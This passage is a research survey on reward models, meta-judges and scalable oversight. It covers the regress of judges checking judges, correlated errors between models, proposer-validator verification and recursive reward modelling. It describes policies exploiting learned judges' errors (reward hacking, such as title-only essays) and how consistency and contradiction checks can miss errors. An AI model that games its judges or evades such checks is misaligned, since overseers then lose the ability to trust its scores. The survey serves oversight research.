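A meta-verifier can keep bad criteria out of a rubric, but it is a language model too, and the one Guan and colleagues used disagreed with human checkers about a fifth of the time. A third model could check the meta-verifier, and a fourth could check the third. This is the "Matryoshka Doll Problem" of Liang and colleagues, named after the Russian dolls that nest inside one another. Their argument comes down to three premises:

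1. A learned judge makes errors, and a model that trains on its scores can exploit them.
2. Only another judge can find those errors.
3. The other judge is learned too, so it has exploitable errors of its own.

The chain of judges then either never ends or ends with people, whose labels are expensive.

An appendix to the paper describes a related problem in which designers add a rule to stop one bad behaviour, the rule introduces a new bias, and they add another rule to correct it. For instance, a penalty for long essays might stop padding but encourage essays that are only a title. This loop can end if each repair leaves smaller errors than the one before.

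Plenty of evidence shows that training exploits a judge's errors, from OpenAI's summaries to the essays that consisted only of a title. How much harm the errors do depends on how strongly training optimizes for the judge's scores. Some mistakes by DeepSeek-GRM's filter are acceptable because no model trains on its ratings. The last judge in a chain therefore only has to be reliable enough for the way the level below uses it.

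### Errors that show up without another judge

The claim that only another judge can find a judge's errors is the weakest of the three. If a judge approves a program that fails its tests, the failure shows that the judge was wrong, so no second judge is needed. CTRL and RLAnything both train on outcomes of this kind.

Checking outcomes misses some errors, though. A faulty program can pass a weak set of tests. Shao and colleagues point out that a model can reach the right answer to a math problem through flawed logic or a lucky mistake. Models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often accept invalid proofs as valid. An essay may have no outcome to check.

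Contradictions can also expose errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a program can detect this without checking which claim is true. Swapping the order of two answers, as J1 does, works the same way, because a judge that changes its verdict was wrong once.

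This check misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent. In the researchers' example, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true claim. The check finds those 6 and misses the other 4. In tests on real models, after a correction for their tendency to answer yes, it found 30% to 78% of such shared errors, depending on the dataset.

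Consistency would be a risky meta-reward. A model that learns to answer pairs of questions consistently rarely contradicts itself, so checking for contradictions would reveal almost none of its remaining errors, however many there are.

### Where each chain ends

A chain can also stop at something other than a learned judge, such as a stored set of labels, a rule or a person. In practice, every method stops somewhere:

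| Method | Where its chain ends |
|---|---|
| Searches that train an agent on each reward function | A fitness function, which a person usually writes |
| MetaRM | Stored human comparisons |
| J1 and RM-R1 | Preference labels, or pairs with a deliberately worse answer |
| RM-NLHF and EnGRICH | Human labels, with human critiques for some pairs |
| Kong and colleagues' proof verifier | Experts' notes on about 2,000 proofs |
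| RLAnything | The success or failure of each attempt |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | The model's own comparisons, after initial training on human rankings |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Mathematicians' scores, then automatic labels in the last two rounds |
| Zhang and colleagues' image verifier | Reference verdicts and boxes, with a rule that measures overlap |
| DUAL RM | A frozen discriminative scorer that learned from preference data, plus a preference label for each pair |
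| CTRL and Critique-RL | Unit tests and known answers |
| MPO | A language model that rewrites the rubric, with no check on the rewrites |
| EvoRubrics | Reference rubrics and a fixed judge |
| EvoLM | A frozen judge, and usually the assumption that newer answers are better |

Most of these chains end with people, directly or indirectly, so the argument is right that human input is hard to avoid. Its claim about cost is less convincing, because people don't have to label every training example if automatic labels can take over later, as in DeepSeekMath-V2.

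Whether a fixed set of labels is enough depends on how much the policy changes. Even when the standard stays the same, as with proofs, old labels may not cover the subtler mistakes of a better policy.

Liang and colleagues present DUAL RM as a way out of the regress. They argue that people don't need a reward for every thought, because the success or failure of their actions corrects them. But the "outcome" in DUAL RM is a number from another learned model, and the first premise applies to that model as much as to any judge. Liang and colleagues themselves say that such scorers often fail on material unlike their training data. The analogy fits CTRL better, because success there means that a program passes its tests.

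### Is each level easier than the one below?

A chain of judges that has to end with a person would still be useful if each level made that person's work easier. Shao and colleagues rely on this when they label proofs automatically, since they assume that checking a listed error is easier than finding one. They add that models also need fewer examples to learn to check errors.

The idea extends an older one, that evaluating is often easier than producing. Finding a route that visits every town on a map exactly once and returns to the start can take an enormous search, but checking a proposed route is quick. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) rely on this assumption in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, but they name an exception. Evaluating a bare "yes" or "no" is no easier than answering the question, although an explanation can make it easier. The same applies to a verdict,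 because a meta-judge that sees only "A is better" has to compare the two answers itself. Checking a verdict can therefore be easier than reaching it only if the judge also writes out its reasoning.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, measured the difference for mathematical solutions. They had gpt-oss-120b assess both whole solutions to research-level problems and single proposed errors in such solutions. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a good one, so guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed errors. The two tests use different cases, and some of the proposed errors may have been imaginary and easy to dismiss.

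A better test is whether splitting the work catches more bad solutions. In Nie and colleagues' system, a proposer looks for errors in the whole solution and in successively smaller pieces of it. A validator then judges each proposed error 16 times, and the system rejects the solution if any error gets enough votes. The table shows the share of invalid solutions each method rejected while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid ones.

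| Method | Undergraduate competition | Research-level problems |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of 16 judgements on the whole solution | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| Proposer and validator | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| Proposer and trained validator | 89.6% | 62.3% |

The new method also did better on the research-level problems with the same amount of computation. But on a third set of problems, training the validator lowered the result from 84.7% to 83.2%. The untrained validator already caught nearly every invalid solution in which the proposer had found a real error, and a better validator can't catch errors the proposer misses.

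Nie and colleagues still relied on human experts for the final judgment when they used the system on real research. It reported mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints they examined, and the experts confirmed them.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested longer chains by giving 32 graduates multiple-choice questions at several levels. At the lowest level, a person answers the question. At the next, a person reads two answers, criticises them and gives a final answer. At each higher level, the person also reads two critiques from the level below. In the last four rows of the table, the questions were harder, and a Qwen model with 7 or 72 billion parameters wrote the answers and critiques that people judged. The table shows the percentage of people's final answers that were right.

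| Task | Own answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people, mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| People judging people, English | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| People judging the 7B model, mathematics | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| People judging the 72B model, mathematics | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| People judging the 7B model, English | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
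| People judging the 72B model, English | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

When people judged people, accuracy rose at every level. Much of the rise came from extra work, because a third-level judgement builds on six earlier pieces of work. A majority vote of seven independent answers takes about the same effort, and it was 85.9% accurate in mathematics and 57.0% in English. The chain of judgements was 8 to 10 points more accurate than the vote.

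When people judged a model, the third level was worse than the second in three of four cases. Each task had 64 questions, so each drop amounts to one to three questions. These drops don't show that the third level hurts, but there is little reason to add it.

Models judging their own work gained even less. When Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model saw two wrong answers or critiques, it recovered the right answer less than 2% of the time at every level. When exactly one of the two was right, it succeeded 52% to 56% of the time, little better than a coin flip. The model is small and dates from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

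### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose a judge is wrong about 20% of answers and a meta-judge catches 80% of its errors. Then only 4% of verdicts are wrong and undetected, since 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If both models have the same bias, the meta-judge approves every error and all 20% remain.

The trouble is that a meta-judge's catch rate depends on whose errors it is checking. If it is right about 80% of answers in general, it catches 80% of this judge's errors only if the two err independently. With error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, Gorbett and colleagues give the share that both get wrong as

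$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

With both error rates at 20%, this is $0.04 + 0.16\rho$:

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | They disagree | Errors among verdicts they agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 5.9% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 24% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 20% |

In half of the disagreements, the judge was right and the meta-judge was wrong, so a system that always sided with the meta-judge would have the meta-judge's 20% error rate, even if the two judges' errors were uncorrelated. The 4% figure is useful only if the system discards the disputed verdicts or has a more reliable way to settle them.

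Gorbett and colleagues found that the correlation averaged 0.25 in the yes-or-no answers of 15 open models from five families. In another comparison, based on the models' internal activity instead of their answers, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with a second way of reading the activity.

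The formula suggests that accuracy matters more than variety. Lowering the correlation from 0.25 to 0.15 reduces the shared errors from 8% to 6.4%, while keeping it at 0.25 and halving the meta-judge's error rate reduces them to 5%.

But more accurate models may share more of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model that graded others by its own answers overrated weaker models because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them. It also underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

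Judges that grade with rubrics show the same pattern. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among permitted answers without writing text. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% if the errors were independent. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a system that keeps Jev's confident verdicts and sends the rest to a language model. Even with the confidence cut-off chosen in hindsight, the system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points.

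Some of these shared errors may be faults in the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch note that most of the judges gave lower scores than the human raters on average, which could reflect unwritten rating conventions. Gehrmann reports a similar result for judging whether an article supports its summary, where Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters.

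In these experiments, two models judge the same material, whereas a meta-judge also reads the judge's reasoning. Reading that reasoning could make a mistake easier to see, or it could lead the meta-judge to repeat the mistake.

The risk is greatest when the same model judges and then checks its own verdicts. Suppose the judge's 20% error rate consists of 12 points from blind spots, where it is always wrong, and 8 points from slips, which it makes on some readings but not others. If a second reading catches 80% of the slips and none of the blind spots, 13.6% of verdicts are still wrong. More readings can bring this close to 12% but never below it. The false proof that three Nemotron versions accepted 24 times appears to fall in such a blind spot.

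The model in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* has the least protection against its own errors, because nothing outside it corrects it after the initial training. DeepSeekMath-V2 also trains one model both to check proofs and to check assessments of them, but it relies on mathematicians' scores for both tasks until the last two rounds. Using one model twice can still help if the second task is substantially different from the first. In Nie and colleagues' system, the proposer and the validator start as the same model, and the gain comes from replacing a broad search with a narrow question.

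### Recursive reward modelling

In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed a different kind of chain, called recursive reward modelling. Trained assistants help a person judge the policy, whereas a meta-judge would score the judge. People first train an assistant on a task they can evaluate unaided. That assistant then helps them evaluate a more capable one on a harder task, and so on.

One example is a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading each novel to score it would take far too long, so AI assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. A person uses this material to score the novel. Each assistant has a narrower task than writing a novel, and people train it with its own reward model.

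A person gives feedback at every level, so the chain of judges ends with people by design. But as the tasks get harder, the assistants do a larger share of the evaluation. If they leave out some aspect of the work, such as whether the plot makes sense, training can change that aspect in any direction without affecting the score. Leike and colleagues suggest having one assistant propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for what is missing.

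They leave open whether small mistakes by one assistant cause larger ones in the next. They argue that if errors stay within bounds, a chain of assistants can be trusted step by step, as in a proof by induction.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar chain in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The chain works only if every step does, so three steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 73% of the time. Adding steps can still help, because each overseer then faces a smaller gap in ability. But if the overseer is at a disadvantage even against a model of equal general ability, a single step appears to be best.

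In an early experiment, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested a single level of assistance. It used questions that specialists could answer but that neither the participants nor the AI systems of the time could answer reliably alone. Participants who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or unaided participants. The researchers could measure this only because specialists knew the answers.
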